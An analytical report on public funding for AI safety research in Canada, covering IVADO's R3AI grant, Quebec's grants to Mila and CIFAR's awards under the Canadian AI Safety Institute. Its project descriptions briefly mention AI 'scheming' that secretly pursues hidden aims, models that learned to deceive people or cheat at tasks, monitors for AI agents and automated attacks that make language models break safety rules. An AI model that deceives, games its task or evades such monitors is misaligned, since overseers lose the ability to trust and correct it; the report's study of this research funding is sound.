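IVADO is a consortium of Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill. It shares many members with Mila but is a separate organisation with its own budget. In April 2023, it announced a $124.5 million federal grant for R3AI (robust, reasoning and responsible AI), or about $17.8 million a year over seven years (IVADO, 2023). IVADO said it would use the grant to generate a total of $500 million, about three-quarters of which has to come from other sources.

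The grant came from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which the research councils run to support very large university projects. The Government of Canada (2023) said the grant was part of a $1.4 billion investment in 11 such projects. It was IVADO's second grant from the fund, after $93 million in 2016.

R3AI's annual grant is more than three times the average value of Mila's business contract, but five universities share it. The grant funds researchers in medicine, law, ecology, logistics and computer science, and many of them have no connection to Mila.

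### How much of R3AI is safety research

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *R3AI* summary identifies two problems for the project to solve. Current AI is unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data, and the way organisations deploy AI is poorly matched to ethical, legal and social conditions. The summary calls the second problem "misalignment", a word that safety researchers normally use for AI systems whose goals differ from those of their designers. It doesn't mention loss of control, although the name makes R3AI sound like a safety project. The project's priority sectors are new molecules, environmental emergencies and health systems.

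In March 2024, IVADO named the leaders of ten research clusters (IVADO, 2024). One cluster covers AI safety and alignment and is led by Bengio, Christopher Pal of Polytechnique Montréal and Dhanya Sridhar of Université de Montréal. The other nine cover neuroscience, machine learning, language, responsible governance, ethics and Indigenous engagement, molecules and materials, the environment, health, and supply chains. When the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened that November, IVADO's *Mobilizing for safe AI* (2024) presented the safety and responsible governance clusters as IVADO's research contribution to safe AI.

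The clusters receive only part of the grant. IVADO's *Opening remarks*, the introduction to its 2023–24 annual report, lists their combined budget as $30 million over seven years and says 176 leaders and researchers are taking part. IVADO also funds postdoctoral fellowships, training and work with companies, and it supported the hiring of 21 professors in 2023 and 2024.

If the ten clusters receive equal amounts, the safety cluster gets $3 million over seven years, which is about $430,000 a year and 2.4% of the R3AI grant. Adding the governance and ethics clusters would bring the total for AI safety, broadly defined, to $9 million, or 7.2%. The real shares could differ because IVADO had no obligation to divide the money equally.

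These estimates leave out safety work elsewhere in R3AI. Some of the new professors may study safety, and the machine-learning cluster works on making algorithms more robust. IVADO and Quebec's research fund also support a chair in software quality for Foutse Khomh, a professor at Polytechnique Montréal who belongs to the safety cluster. His group found flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. ISED's loose definition of AI safety could cover almost the whole $124.5 million, but most of that would be research on subjects such as health care, forests and supply chains.

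The safety cluster does both kinds of safety research. IVADO says on its general page about the clusters that the group should work on possible loss of control of very powerful AI and on misuse by criminals, terrorists or hostile states. But the cluster gave considerable attention to present-day systems in its first research plan. IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024), a set of slides from the launch, describes plans to study bias in language models, attacks on AI agents that use the web, and the behaviour of AI in unfamiliar physical settings, such as simulated driving.

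The same slides include research that matters more for advanced systems. Researchers on one set of projects study when people can trust the explanations a language model gives for its answers, and whether a second network could check those explanations for consistency. Researchers on another set are trying to build models that assign probabilities to several explanations of the data instead of settling on one. They also study how to reliably estimate whether an action would break a safety rule. A system that could express its uncertainty this way might be able to refuse actions that were too risky. A third set of projects covers whether AI agents exploit or manipulate each other during negotiations, and whether different training could make them cooperate.

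IVADO's *AI safety and alignment* page lists 12 projects in the cluster. One, by David Krueger, replicates work on "scheming", in which an AI system appears to cooperate with people while secretly pursuing another aim. This is clearly advanced-AI safety research, and the projects on attacks against web agents and on trustworthy explanations arguably are too. Measuring bias is broad AI safety, and some of the work on visualising neural networks could serve almost any purpose.

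How much money goes to advanced-AI safety therefore depends on which projects one counts. If all 12 receive equal amounts, Krueger's gets about $36,000 a year, perhaps enough for one doctoral student. Counting the whole cluster gives an upper figure of $430,000 a year, less than twice the estimated combined value of Bengio's and Krueger's chairs. Not all of that can go to Mila professors, because the cluster includes researchers from outside Mila.

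### The next round, from 2027 to 2030

IVADO is now choosing the research clusters for the last three years of the programme. Its call for proposals offers up to $20 million for 8 to 12 clusters, with a maximum of $1.95 million each (IVADO, 2026). If the original $30 million budget still applies, this leaves about $10 million for the first phase, so the average cluster could receive much more each year than before.

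IVADO has committed to the federal fund that its new clusters will cover the ten existing themes, including safety. This earmarks money for safety but does not guarantee an amount. One safety cluster could receive up to $650,000 a year. IVADO also plans to support up to three clusters on new themes and encourages proposals that match the priorities of AI for All, which include safe and trustworthy AI. A second cluster could therefore work partly on safety, but IVADO has not promised one.

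The suggested team size is four to eight people, so the maximum award would provide about $163,000 a year per member for a team of four and about $81,000 for a team of eight. The average Canada CIFAR AI Chair awarded in May 2026 falls between the two, at $114,000 a year. At least 10% of the budget must support the involvement of early-career researchers.

Mila's professors can apply for the IVADO funding, but Mila can't receive it. The principal investigator must hold a post at one of IVADO's five universities, and only university researchers are eligible for funding. Outside organisations can join as unpaid partners, so LawZero's staff could collaborate with a funded safety team, but IVADO would not pay for their work. Teams had until July 31, 2026, to submit a letter of intent, and IVADO plans to announce its decisions on February 5, 2027. Funding for the chosen teams runs from March 1,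 2027, to February 28, 2030.

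## Quebec's grants to Mila

Quebec's economy ministry, unlike IVADO, pays Mila directly. It has announced three large grants since 2018: up to $80 million over five years, $21 million over three years, and $36 million over a period it hasn't made public.

Any Quebec grant of $1 million or more needs cabinet approval, on the recommendation of the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees spending. The cabinet approves the grant in a decree that sets a maximum amount, the fiscal years and the purpose. The ministry and Mila then sign an agreement with the detailed conditions. A decree is therefore better evidence of what Quebec has committed than a press release.

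### Up to $80 million from 2018

In June 2018, Dominique Anglade, the economy minister in Quebec's Liberal government, announced a provincial AI strategy. Under the strategy, Quebec would give Mila up to $80 million over five years (Mila, 2018). A steering committee had proposed the funding in a report that May. By January 2019, according to Mila, Pierre Boivin was both the committee's co-chair and the chair of Mila's board.

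On March 27, 2019, Quebec's cabinet approved two AI grants (*Gazette officielle du Québec*, 2019). Decree 301-2019 authorised up to $35 million for IVADO Labs, which develops AI for industry. Decree 302-2019 authorised up to $32.5 million for Mila's operations and for developing the province's AI cluster. The cabinet assigned all of Mila's grant to the 2018–19 fiscal year, which ended four days later, rather than dividing it into five equal payments.

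Both grants were part of a $100 million package for AI in the first budget of the Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ), which had defeated the Liberals in October 2018. The money was available immediately, according to Research Money's *CAQ delivers “pragmatic” inaugural Budget with a focus on artificial intelligence*. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, told the publication that most AI funding at the time was for applied research and not necessarily for new algorithms.

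The $32.5 million was probably the first instalment of the $80 million, since the decree describes Mila as a body set up to carry out the 2018 strategy, and the amount is close to two years' funding at $16 million a year. If Quebec paid nothing more under that strategy, Mila received an average of $6.5 million a year over the five years. The true average is therefore between $6.5 million and $16 million a year.

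### $21 million from 2023

In decree 375-2023, published in the *Gazette officielle du Québec* (2023), the cabinet authorised the next large grant to Mila, of up to $21 million, with a maximum of $7 million in each fiscal year from 2022–23 to 2024–25. The money was for Mila's operations and for a project to consolidate a network of university excellence in AI and train new researchers. Mila appears to have received the full yearly amount at least once, because its July 2025 registration lists $7.2 million from the ministry. The excess over $7 million presumably came from another provincial programme.

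Quebec seems to have paid Mila $7 million a year under the 2023 grant, and might have paid between $6.5 million and $16 million a year in the first period. If it paid $16 million, its funding fell by 56%, or about 63% after inflation, since Canadian consumer prices rose about 18% between 2018 and 2023. If it paid $6.5 million, its funding rose slightly before inflation and fell by about 9% after it.

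The purpose of the money had also narrowed by 2023. In 2019, Quebec was helping to build an AI cluster as well as paying for Mila's operations, and Mila was moving into a new building. By 2023 the institute was established, so part of any fall in funding may reflect the end of start-up costs. The figures show that the $16 million rate from the 2018 announcement is a poor guide to what Mila can expect each year, but they don't show that Quebec halved Mila's research budget.

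### $36 million in 2026

The 2023 grant covered fiscal years up to March 31, 2025. On March 25, 2025, the provincial budget set aside $22 million over two years to continue Mila's funding. Aéro Montréal (2025), an aerospace industry group, said the money was for partnerships to deploy and adopt AI, while BetaKit's *Québec budget overhauls innovation tax credits, earmarks millions for tariff impacts* described it as funding for research activities. Both could be right, since the ministry had said the 2023 grant would support university research as well as companies' use of AI.

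On February 27, 2026, Jean Boulet, then the economy minister, announced $36 million for Mila. Neither the ministry's release, *Appui à Mila* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2026), nor Mila's announcement (2026) gives a term or a yearly amount. The grant would provide $18 million per year over two years, $12 million over three, or $7.2 million over five, which is barely more per year than the previous grant.

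The $36 million grant announced in February 2026 seems most likely to cover three years starting in April 2025. Quebec approved both the 2019 and 2023 grants in the last days of the first fiscal year they covered, so a February 2026 announcement would fit a grant beginning in 2025–26. An April 2025 start would also leave no gap after the 2023 grant, which lasted three years. Over three years, the new grant would average $12 million a year, close to the $11 million a year in the 2025 budget, if the grant includes that money.

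This estimate may be wrong. The innovation strategy behind the grant ends in 2027, so the ministry may have intended to spend the whole grant within two years. BetaKit also described the $36 million as fresh funding, so it may be in addition to the $22 million.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | Up to $80 million | Five years from 2018 | $16 million |
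| Decree of March 2019 (probably part of the $80 million) | Up to $32.5 million | 2018–19 | $32.5 million |
| Decree of March 2023 | Up to $21 million | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | $7 million |
| Budget of March 2025 | $22 million | Two years | $11 million |
| Announcement of February 2026 (may include the $22 million) | $36 million | Not published | $18 million over two years, $12 million over three |

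If Mila is getting $12 million a year, Quebec has restored its funding to three-quarters of the rate it promised in 2018, or roughly 60% after inflation, a substantial recovery from 2023. However, late approvals make this money hard to plan around. In 2022–23, the cabinet authorised that year's $7 million only when the fiscal year was almost over. An institute in that position can keep paying its existing staff if it has reserves or other income, but promising a new safety researcher three years of salary would be risky.

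### SQRI² and who else draws on it

Quebec funded both the 2023 and 2026 grants through SQRI², its research and innovation investment strategy for 2022 to 2027. The strategy is worth more than $7.5 billion, of which about $1.3 billion was new money. Mila (2022) reported that $217.2 million would go to AI, including $125 million in additional funding. The other $92.2 million was presumably money Quebec had already planned to spend. AI accounts for less than 3% of the strategy.

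The additional $125 million was for university research, training, AI projects in businesses, new AI companies, and helping businesses consider the social effects of AI. Safety could fit under research, and some broad safety work could fit under social effects, but safety has no budget line of its own.

Mila's two grants add up to $57 million, or 26% of the $217.2 million. Several other organisations and companies also receive AI money under the strategy:

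- IVADO received $8 million until 2026. According to IVADO (2024), the money would pay for programmes to help Quebec organisations adopt AI and for part of the consortium's operating costs.
- In April 2025, the ministry awarded about $11.1 million to 15 company projects in AI and quantum technology, as the Gouvernement du Québec's *Plus de 11 M$ pour soutenir l'intelligence artificielle québécoise* (2025) sets out.
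- In May 2026, it awarded nearly $17.8 million to another 18 projects, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec soutient 18 projets d'innovation pour accélérer l'adoption de l'IA* (2026).

Together with Mila's grants, these come to about $94 million. Quebec also supports AI research facilities elsewhere. *Décret 289-2024* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024), which cites SQRI², authorised up to $19.35 million for McGill to buy advanced computing equipment between 2023–24 and 2026–27. Another decree (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023) authorised up to $3 million over three years to help run an AI institute at Université Laval, a seventh of what Mila could receive over the same three years.

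Mila is therefore the largest single recipient on this list, but it shares the strategy's AI money with companies whose projects are likely to produce economic results sooner. The ministry described the $125 million as money for measures related to AI when it announced Mila's grants, but as support for the adoption of AI and related technologies when it announced the company projects. A study of whether AI models deceive their users fits the second description less well, unless a company wants to use the results.

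### What "ethical and responsible" covers

The 2023 decree doesn't mention ethics, responsible AI or safety. The ministry's release three weeks later, the Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), has a headline about supporting ethical and responsible research, and describes the decree's network of university excellence as a network of excellence in responsible research. Mila (2023) described the same work in English as socially beneficial AI research.

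The difference matters because the cabinet approved the purpose in the decree, not the one in the headline. The decree leaves the detailed conditions to the grant agreement, which could still contain an ethics or safety requirement. But the decree and the two announcements don't reserve any of the $21 million for safety or name a safety project that Mila has to deliver.

The ministry put less emphasis on responsibility in its 2026 release. The headline was about Quebec's world leadership in AI, and the ministry said the grant would help consolidate a university network of international calibre. It mentioned ethical and responsible development only as a field in which Mila helps make Quebec a leader. It listed aerospace, life sciences, quantum technology, and security and defence among the industries that would benefit. Boulet told the Montreal radio station 98.5 FM that the money would fund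 AI research projects, including partnerships with McGill, Université de Montréal and Polytechnique.

Neither release defines responsible AI, but the speakers' reasons for supporting it give some idea of what they meant. In 2023, Pierre Fitzgibbon, then the economy minister, said responsible AI was essential for businesses to accept and integrate the technology. In 2026, Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, called it a competitive advantage. Both are reasons to build AI that customers and the public can trust, and they would justify broad AI safety research. They give less support to research on the risk of losing control of highly capable systems, because a company can sell a useful product today without solving that problem.

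On the day of the 2023 announcement, Fitzgibbon and other provincial representatives joined a roundtable with Bengio and Pisano on recent advances in AI and the need to govern it better. The cabinet had approved the decree three weeks earlier, so the discussion could not have changed the grant's stated purpose. In the announcement, Bengio discussed pandemics, health, climate change, and the governance and ethics of AI, but not loss of control.

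In July 2020, Quebec's ministry of international relations gave Mila $65,000 to run the deliberative part of UNESCO's worldwide online consultation on AI ethics, according to the Gouvernement du Québec (2020). That is less than 1% of one year's funding under the 2023 grant, and a public consultation is not technical safety research. But the ministry specified the work it wanted and paid for it, and it could fund a set of safety experiments the same way.

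Some company projects under SQRI² are closer to safety research than anything in the public terms of Mila's grants. In 2025, the technology company Thales received about $384,000 for a project on efficient learning methods and ways to check the robustness of AI in realistic industrial conditions. In 2026, Solutions Humanitas received about $406,000 to work on certifying AI that is built into devices and can explain its results. Solutions marketing Parachute received about $159,000 for a project on evaluating models. Judging by their titles, all three projects count as broad AI safety. Their funding totals about $950,000, none of which goes to Mila.

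Quebec also supports separate organisations for responsible AI. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Rapport du Comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle* explains that the 2018 strategy aimed to establish an international centre of expertise on the subject. When the ministry described its commitment to responsible AI in 2023, it cited its support for an observatory on the social effects of AI and a Montreal centre working with the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. The ministry may therefore see Mila mainly as a research and training institute, and expect others to do much of the work on ethics.

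Mila can still spend provincial money on advanced-AI safety. Because the 2019 and 2023 decrees both cover operations, Mila could probably use some of the money to pay an engineer who runs experiments on deceptive models, or the manager of a safety team. But this would be at Mila's discretion, and the next director could choose differently. The public terms of these grants don't earmark any money for AI safety, so the grants don't add to the earmarked total.

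### What renewal depends on

Quebec's support for Mila has survived one change of government. The Gouvernement du Québec's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* records that Liberal premier Philippe Couillard's government backed the original AI cluster. Anglade then promised Mila the $80 million, and three months after the CAQ took power, Boivin was still telling people to expect the full sum. Ministers have changed often since. According to BetaKit, Christopher Skeete and Christine Fréchette took charge of the innovation strategy after Fitzgibbon. By early 2026, Boulet was announcing the new grant while the CAQ prepared to replace its leader, François Legault.

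This history suggests that Mila is at greater risk from a smaller grant than from a change of party or minister, since a government can keep supporting it in public while giving it much less. The CAQ approved the $32.5 million lump sum in 2019 and the $7 million yearly limit in 2023, and announced the $36 million in 2026.

All of these grants predate the provincial election of October 2026, so the government elected then will make the next funding decision, and it will have a tighter budget. In 2025, the Ministère des Finances du Québec planned to balance the province's books by 2029–30 while adding nearly $12.3 billion in new measures over five years, or about $2.5 billion a year. Its *Budget 2026-2027 Plan budgétaire* provides for about $9.6 billion over six years, or $1.6 billion a year, about a third less. Montréal InVivo's *Strengthening Québec's Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026),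 a response from the life sciences industry, described the 2026 budget as relatively restrained and noted the government's commitment to restoring fiscal balance.

Quebec still had money for technology it considered important. Less than two weeks after the 2026 budget, Luqia (2026), an industrial innovation laboratory formed from two older research centres, announced more than $141 million from the province. That is almost four times Mila's latest grant, although the two may cover different periods. Luqia said the money would help it serve more companies. Mila will probably make a similar economic case when it next asks for money, because both the ministry and Pisano explained its 2026 grant in economic terms.

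When SQRI² ends in 2027, Quebec will also lose the programme it used for Mila's last two large grants. The new government could write another innovation strategy with money for AI, or fund Mila by name in a budget, as the CAQ did in 2025. Either way, a new grant of this size would need cabinet approval and a new agreement, which the ministry could use to require a safety project or reserve part of the money for one. The negotiations would take place around March 2027, when Mila's federal business contract runs out. Mila may then be most anxious to replace general funding and least able to insist on money for a particular field.

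## Public money earmarked for AI safety

Quebec lets Mila decide whether to spend any of its provincial grants on AI safety. The federal government has a separate budget for AI safety through the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). CIFAR runs part of that budget, and Mila's professors can compete for awards from that part.

### Where the first $50 million goes

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched CAISI at Mila's offices in November 2024. That year's federal budget included a $2.4 billion AI package, mostly for computing. CAISI's share was $50 million, or about 2%, though Mila (2024) described the institute as backed by a $2.4 billion investment.

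ISED leads the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which has no power to regulate companies. The institute pays outside experts, through CIFAR, for research that they propose. It also carries out projects that the government chooses, such as testing AI models with similar institutes abroad. The National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, runs these projects and concentrates on priorities like cybersecurity and national security, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024).

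CIFAR's share is $27 million, or 54%. The other $23 million is for ISED and the National Research Council, and there is no breakdown between the two in the launch announcements. University professors might work with the council on some projects, but CIFAR's programme is the part of the budget they can apply to.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada signed contract 515446 with CIFAR on November 8, 2024, four days before the launch. The contract ends on March 31, 2029, so the $27 million averages about $6.1 million a year. The department expects the money to produce scientific knowledge, skills and infrastructure, collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies, and AI safety material that policy makers can use. It also expects CIFAR to help train researchers, keep them in Canada, and share what they learn.

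A professor studying deception in language models could meet these expectations by publishing her results and training students, without the outside partner that Mila's business contract calls for. But the public summary of CIFAR's contract doesn't mention any particular risk, so CIFAR could spend all the money on deepfakes, all on loss of control, or divide it in any way.

A research council advises CIFAR on these choices. Its co-directors are Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of the Vector Institute. Lowey reported that the other nine members came from the three national AI institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. CIFAR calls the programme independent, but CIFAR (2024) also said at the launch that the research would support priorities identified by CAISI, which is part of the government.

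### What CIFAR has awarded

CIFAR announced four sets of awards between June 2025 and March 2026.

| Award | Announced | Projects | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst projects, first round | June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 for one year | $1 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 for one year, with a possible second | $1 million committed |
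| Catalyst projects, second round | March 2026 | 8 | About $125,000 on average | Just over $1 million |

Catalyst projects are small and short, so they are better suited to testing an idea than to building a research group. Proposals for the first projects were due in late February 2025, and CIFAR named the winners on June 4. Each award supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A professor who hires two will have little of the $100,000 left for anything else. A year is also short for a postdoc who has to learn a new subject, run experiments and find the next job.

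Solution Networks are larger teams that develop tools for a specific problem. One of the two is building free software to help courts spot fake evidence and invented material in legal documents. The other is studying why language models misread Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak, as toxic or offensive. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) lists the members of both networks, and none is at Mila.

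CIFAR's general rules for these networks don't suit research on advanced AI well. Each network must have at least one expert in law, ethics or policy, at least one member based where people will use the solution, and two co-directors. The location rule is easy to meet for a solution used in a courtroom, but a team studying whether a future AI system might evade its supervisors would have trouble naming such a place. CIFAR may have relaxed the rules for its safety networks, since it pays them $350,000 a year and its general terms allow $280,000 for a team of six. Still, both have the standard two co-directors and four members.

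The third set of awards is CIFAR's contribution to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. CIFAR made the pledge in 2025, as BetaKit reported in *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The four Canadian projects will cost $660,000 in their first year. The remaining $340,000 would extend only two of them for a second year unless another funder contributes.

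*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the projects. Zhijing Jin of the Vector Institute is using game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave. Linglong Kong of Amii is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has learned to deceive people or cheat at its task. Bei Jiang, also of Amii, is adapting statistical methods to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, is using simulated particle data to study how AI models learn. The teams also receive computing resources, which matter a good deal to academics. Papernot said in 2025 that the federal government's $2 billion computing plan was only keeping academics afloat.

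The second round of Catalyst projects approaches safety through the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists subjects including Indigenous governance of AI, certification of AI for professional roles, and whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change people's political views.

Together, the four sets of awards come to about $4.4 million, or 16% of CIFAR's $27 million contract. Almost a third of the contract's term had passed by the last announcement. To award the rest by March 2029, CIFAR would have to give out about $7.5 million a year, more than twice its pace so far. It may not need to award money that fast, because the contract presumably also covers staff, events and other activities not listed among the awards.

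Even the $4.4 million includes money that researchers have yet to receive. Davidson described the $2.4 million awarded in 2025 as already deployed, but that total matches the full value of ten Catalyst projects and two networks, and the networks run until late 2027. The International Development Research Centre, a federal body that supports research in developing countries, is also paying for part of the Pidgin project, so CIFAR's own contribution could be somewhat lower.

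### What Mila's researchers have received

Researchers at Mila lead five of the 24 projects.

| Leader | Subject | Amount | Kind of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Hidden reasons behind language models' decisions | $100,000 | Advanced |
| Gauthier Gidel | Automated search for weaknesses in language models | $100,000 | Advanced, mainly misuse |
| Foutse Khomh, with two researchers in Alberta | Safety checks for AI in robots, software and cars | $100,000 | Broad |
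| Jackie Cheung, with Jin Guo of McGill | Programmers' control over AI coding tools | $100,000 | Broad, arguably advanced |
| Jean-François Godbout and colleagues | Misinformation and AI literacy | About $125,000 | Broad |

The five awards total about $525,000. Mila's researchers won four of them, worth $400,000, in the first round in June 2025, and have won one since, worth about $125,000, in March 2026. The $125,000 is an average for the second round, because CIFAR didn't publish the size of each award.

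Bengio's project addresses the problem that a language model's explanation of its answer may not be the real basis for it. He plans to use generative flow networks, models that can produce many possible explanations and produce the more probable ones more often. Researchers could then check how accurate the explanations are instead of accepting the first plausible one. Bengio hopes to turn this into a monitor for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), which is close to LawZero's aim.

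Gidel is looking for inputs that make language models break their safety rules. Researchers can already use optimisation to find small changes to a picture that fool image-recognition systems. Gidel wants to adapt these methods to text, so that a program can find weaknesses faster than people can. Developers could use the attacks it finds to test and retrain their models before release.

The other three projects are closer to everyday uses of AI. Khomh and his colleagues are developing tests for models that handle several types of data, such as text and images. Cheung and Guo are interviewing programmers, designing interfaces with them, and testing whether the interfaces give programmers more control over AI-written code. Godbout's team will run experiments in English and French on how well AI can correct people's mistaken beliefs, and will add the results to fact-checking tools such as Veracity.

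Some of the $525,000 goes to people outside Mila, because Khomh, Cheung and Godbout share their awards with researchers elsewhere. Two Mila professors, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung, also belong to a project led from the University of Toronto on protecting AI systems from false information in their databases. If the named researchers on each project split its award equally, Mila's members get about $390,000. The six projects together are worth $625,000.

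Mila does less well here than in the chairs programme by either measure. It has about 30% of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs but leads projects worth only 12% of the safety awards. The difference is mostly because Mila leads no projects in the two largest kinds of award, the Solution Networks and the Alignment Project. CIFAR names only the winners, so it is unclear whether Mila's professors applied and lost or didn't apply.

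These totals leave out Mila's AI Safety Studio, which builds tools instead of doing academic research. Its head told University Affairs (*Mila aims to make chatbots safer*) that it had a practical mission with deliverables. Mila (2025) launched the studio on October 10, 2025, with a project to make chatbots safer for young people in psychological distress. In July 2026, Mila (2026) and Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) released an early version of the studio's first tool, an open-source model that runs during a conversation and is meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging a young person's suicide.

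Davidson included the studio's work on companion chatbots among the projects awarded in 2025, but didn't give an amount. The ten Catalyst projects and two networks already account for all of that year's $2.4 million. CIFAR may be paying for the studio from another part of the $27 million, or it may have included the studio in its review only because Mila is a partner in the programme. The same review includes a Vector Institute study of 11 AI models that isn't among the 12 awards either, which makes separate payments to the institutes more plausible. A payment of $525,000 for the studio would double Mila's total.

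IVADO's safety cluster, at an estimated $430,000 a year, is the other source of earmarked federal money. Adding all of it to the $400,000 in Catalyst awards gives at most about $830,000 for the year from mid-2025, excluding the studio, the Toronto-led project and any chair money spent on safety.

Only part of this supports advanced-AI safety. Among the CIFAR awards, Bengio's project clearly qualifies because it is about monitoring autonomous systems. Gidel's probably does too, since someone who can get around a capable model's safety rules can use it to do serious harm. The two awards total $200,000, or 38% of the $525,000. Cheung and Guo's project fits better with the other $325,000 because it is about how today's programmers work with coding assistants, but its title mentions "meaningful control", and including it would raise the advanced-AI safety figure to $300,000. The studio's suicide-prevention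 tool is also broad rather than advanced AI safety, so any CIFAR money for the studio would reduce the advanced share.

### The dispute over scope

In a webinar in February 2025, as researchers were preparing the first proposals, Régis and Papernot said they planned to begin with known and emerging risks rather than threats to human survival. The near-term risks Lowey reported from the event were deepfakes, misinformation, privacy, bias and discrimination. Hemmadi (2025) had reported similar subjects two weeks earlier: how to identify AI-generated content, what happens when developers train models on the output of other models, and how to protect privacy in health care.

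This was narrower than CIFAR's programme page, which includes long-term risks. CAISI's list of the risks it was set up to study also includes systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. An applicant who read only these pages would reasonably expect the programme to welcome research on loss of control.

CIFAR also chose the international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio, as the first roadmap for its priorities. The report surveys many kinds of risk, and the co-directors could choose which to prioritize. According to BetaKit, for example, it covers environmental harm, which Régis and Papernot said they would not fund. Choosing the report therefore did not commit CIFAR to funding research on loss of control, although Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about that risk.

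A new programme has good reasons to begin with present harms. People are already losing money to scams and seeing fake political videos, so researchers can measure the damage and test whether a remedy works. The programme also has to attract researchers from other fields, and more of them know about privacy or bias than about deceptive AI. Some of the research also applies to future risks. Papernot pointed out that even developers understand little about how general-purpose models work. Learning more would help with both biased decisions and loss of control.

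One main argument against this is that research on controlling highly capable systems could take years, so a programme that waits until the danger is obvious may produce its results too late. Another is that companies and regulators have commercial and political reasons to deal with scams and privacy, but less reason to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet, so that research depends more on public money. The programme has only $27 million until 2029, and a slow start would use up much of that time.

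In practice, the co-directors' statement was a starting preference rather than a ban. Four months later, CIFAR funded Bengio's project on monitoring AI agents. It also funded work by Gillian Hadfield of the Vector Institute on using debate to align AI systems with human values, and by her colleague Sheila McIlraith on turning written instructions into formal rules for AI agents. In early 2026, Davidson included loss of human control in her description of the programme's aims, and CIFAR announced the four Alignment Project awards.

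If these three projects, Gidel's project and the whole $1 million for the Alignment Project count as advanced-AI safety, they make up $1.4 million of the $4.4 million, or about a third. The share falls to about a quarter without Kahn's project, which is about how models learn in general. Most of the advanced-AI safety money therefore came through a partnership led from London, and much less came through CIFAR's own calls for proposals. Mila leads none of the Alignment Project awards, so it missed the programme's main source of money for the subject on which Bengio is most prominent.

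### Safety as a route to adoption

By the time CIFAR announced its first awards, the federal government was talking more about the economic value of AI. Mark Carney's government had appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister and was about to host the G7 summit. Karadeglija (2025), in *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, reported that the government planned to prioritize AI's economic potential at the summit, and that other countries had also shifted their attention from safety to adoption.

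Safety and adoption were linked from the beginning. When CIFAR announced its role in CAISI in 2024, it argued that doubts about safety were keeping Canadian businesses from using AI. Régis and Papernot made a similar argument the following February, with Papernot calling safety a prerequisite for adoption. ISED then made this the central idea of the national strategy, AI for All. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and identifies low trust as one of the main obstacles.

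This argument probably helped preserve the safety budget. A government that mainly wants growth can keep paying for safety research if it believes the research will make people more willing to use AI. CIFAR kept its contract and continued to make awards after the change in emphasis.

But the argument also favours some research over the rest. Mila's studio fits the strategy well, because a filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide addresses a fear parents already have. Research on deceptive AI fits less easily, because a successful study might show that a popular product is less trustworthy than customers think. However, AI for All also notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. A government that saw this fear as a serious obstacle to adoption would have a reason to fund research on loss of control too.

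The funding prioritises regional AI programmes over safety. BetaKit's *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up* reported that the government confirmed the strategy's $500 million for regional programmes over five years in October 2026. That is ten times what AI for All promises CAISI.

### The second $50 million

In AI for All, the government promised $50 million to expand CAISI's capabilities. The institute's launch budget was also $50 million, and CIFAR's references before June 2026 to a $50 million investment are to that earlier funding.

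The government hasn't said how long the new money will last. If the $50 million covers all five years of AI for All, CAISI will receive an additional $10 million a year. Over a shorter period, it would receive more each year but need another renewal sooner.

The government also hasn't stated whether the $50 million is in addition to the first budget. The word "expand" suggests that it is, and CIFAR's contract runs until March 2029. If so, CAISI's two budgets would total $100 million. But if the new money has to last until 2031, some of it may be used to continue existing work after CIFAR's contract ends. The institute would then grow for about three years and could shrink in the last two.

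The amount that will go to outside researchers matters more for Mila. The government wants CAISI to track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate AI models transparently. CIFAR could run the technical research, but government staff could do all three. BetaKit's June 2026 report described the strategy as a boost for safety research at the national AI institutes, although the government promised this money to CAISI, not to the institutes.

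Past shares give a rough estimate of what Mila might receive. If CIFAR again received 54% of the $50 million, it would have another $27 million. If Mila's researchers then led projects worth 12% of that, they would receive about $3.2 million, or $650,000 a year over five years. This is more than they have won so far, but the estimate is probably too high because it assumes that CIFAR would spend all of its money on awards. If the government kept all the money for its own staff and the National Research Council, Mila might receive nothing.

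Later announcements have done little to settle this. Solomon renewed Canada's partnership with the UK on AI security in October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The renewal could lead to more joint awards like those of the Alignment Project, but it is not a budget. Gowling WLG's summary of the most prominent AI measures in the November 2026 federal budget includes a $150 million commitment to LawZero, which is separate from Mila, but no new money for CAISI.

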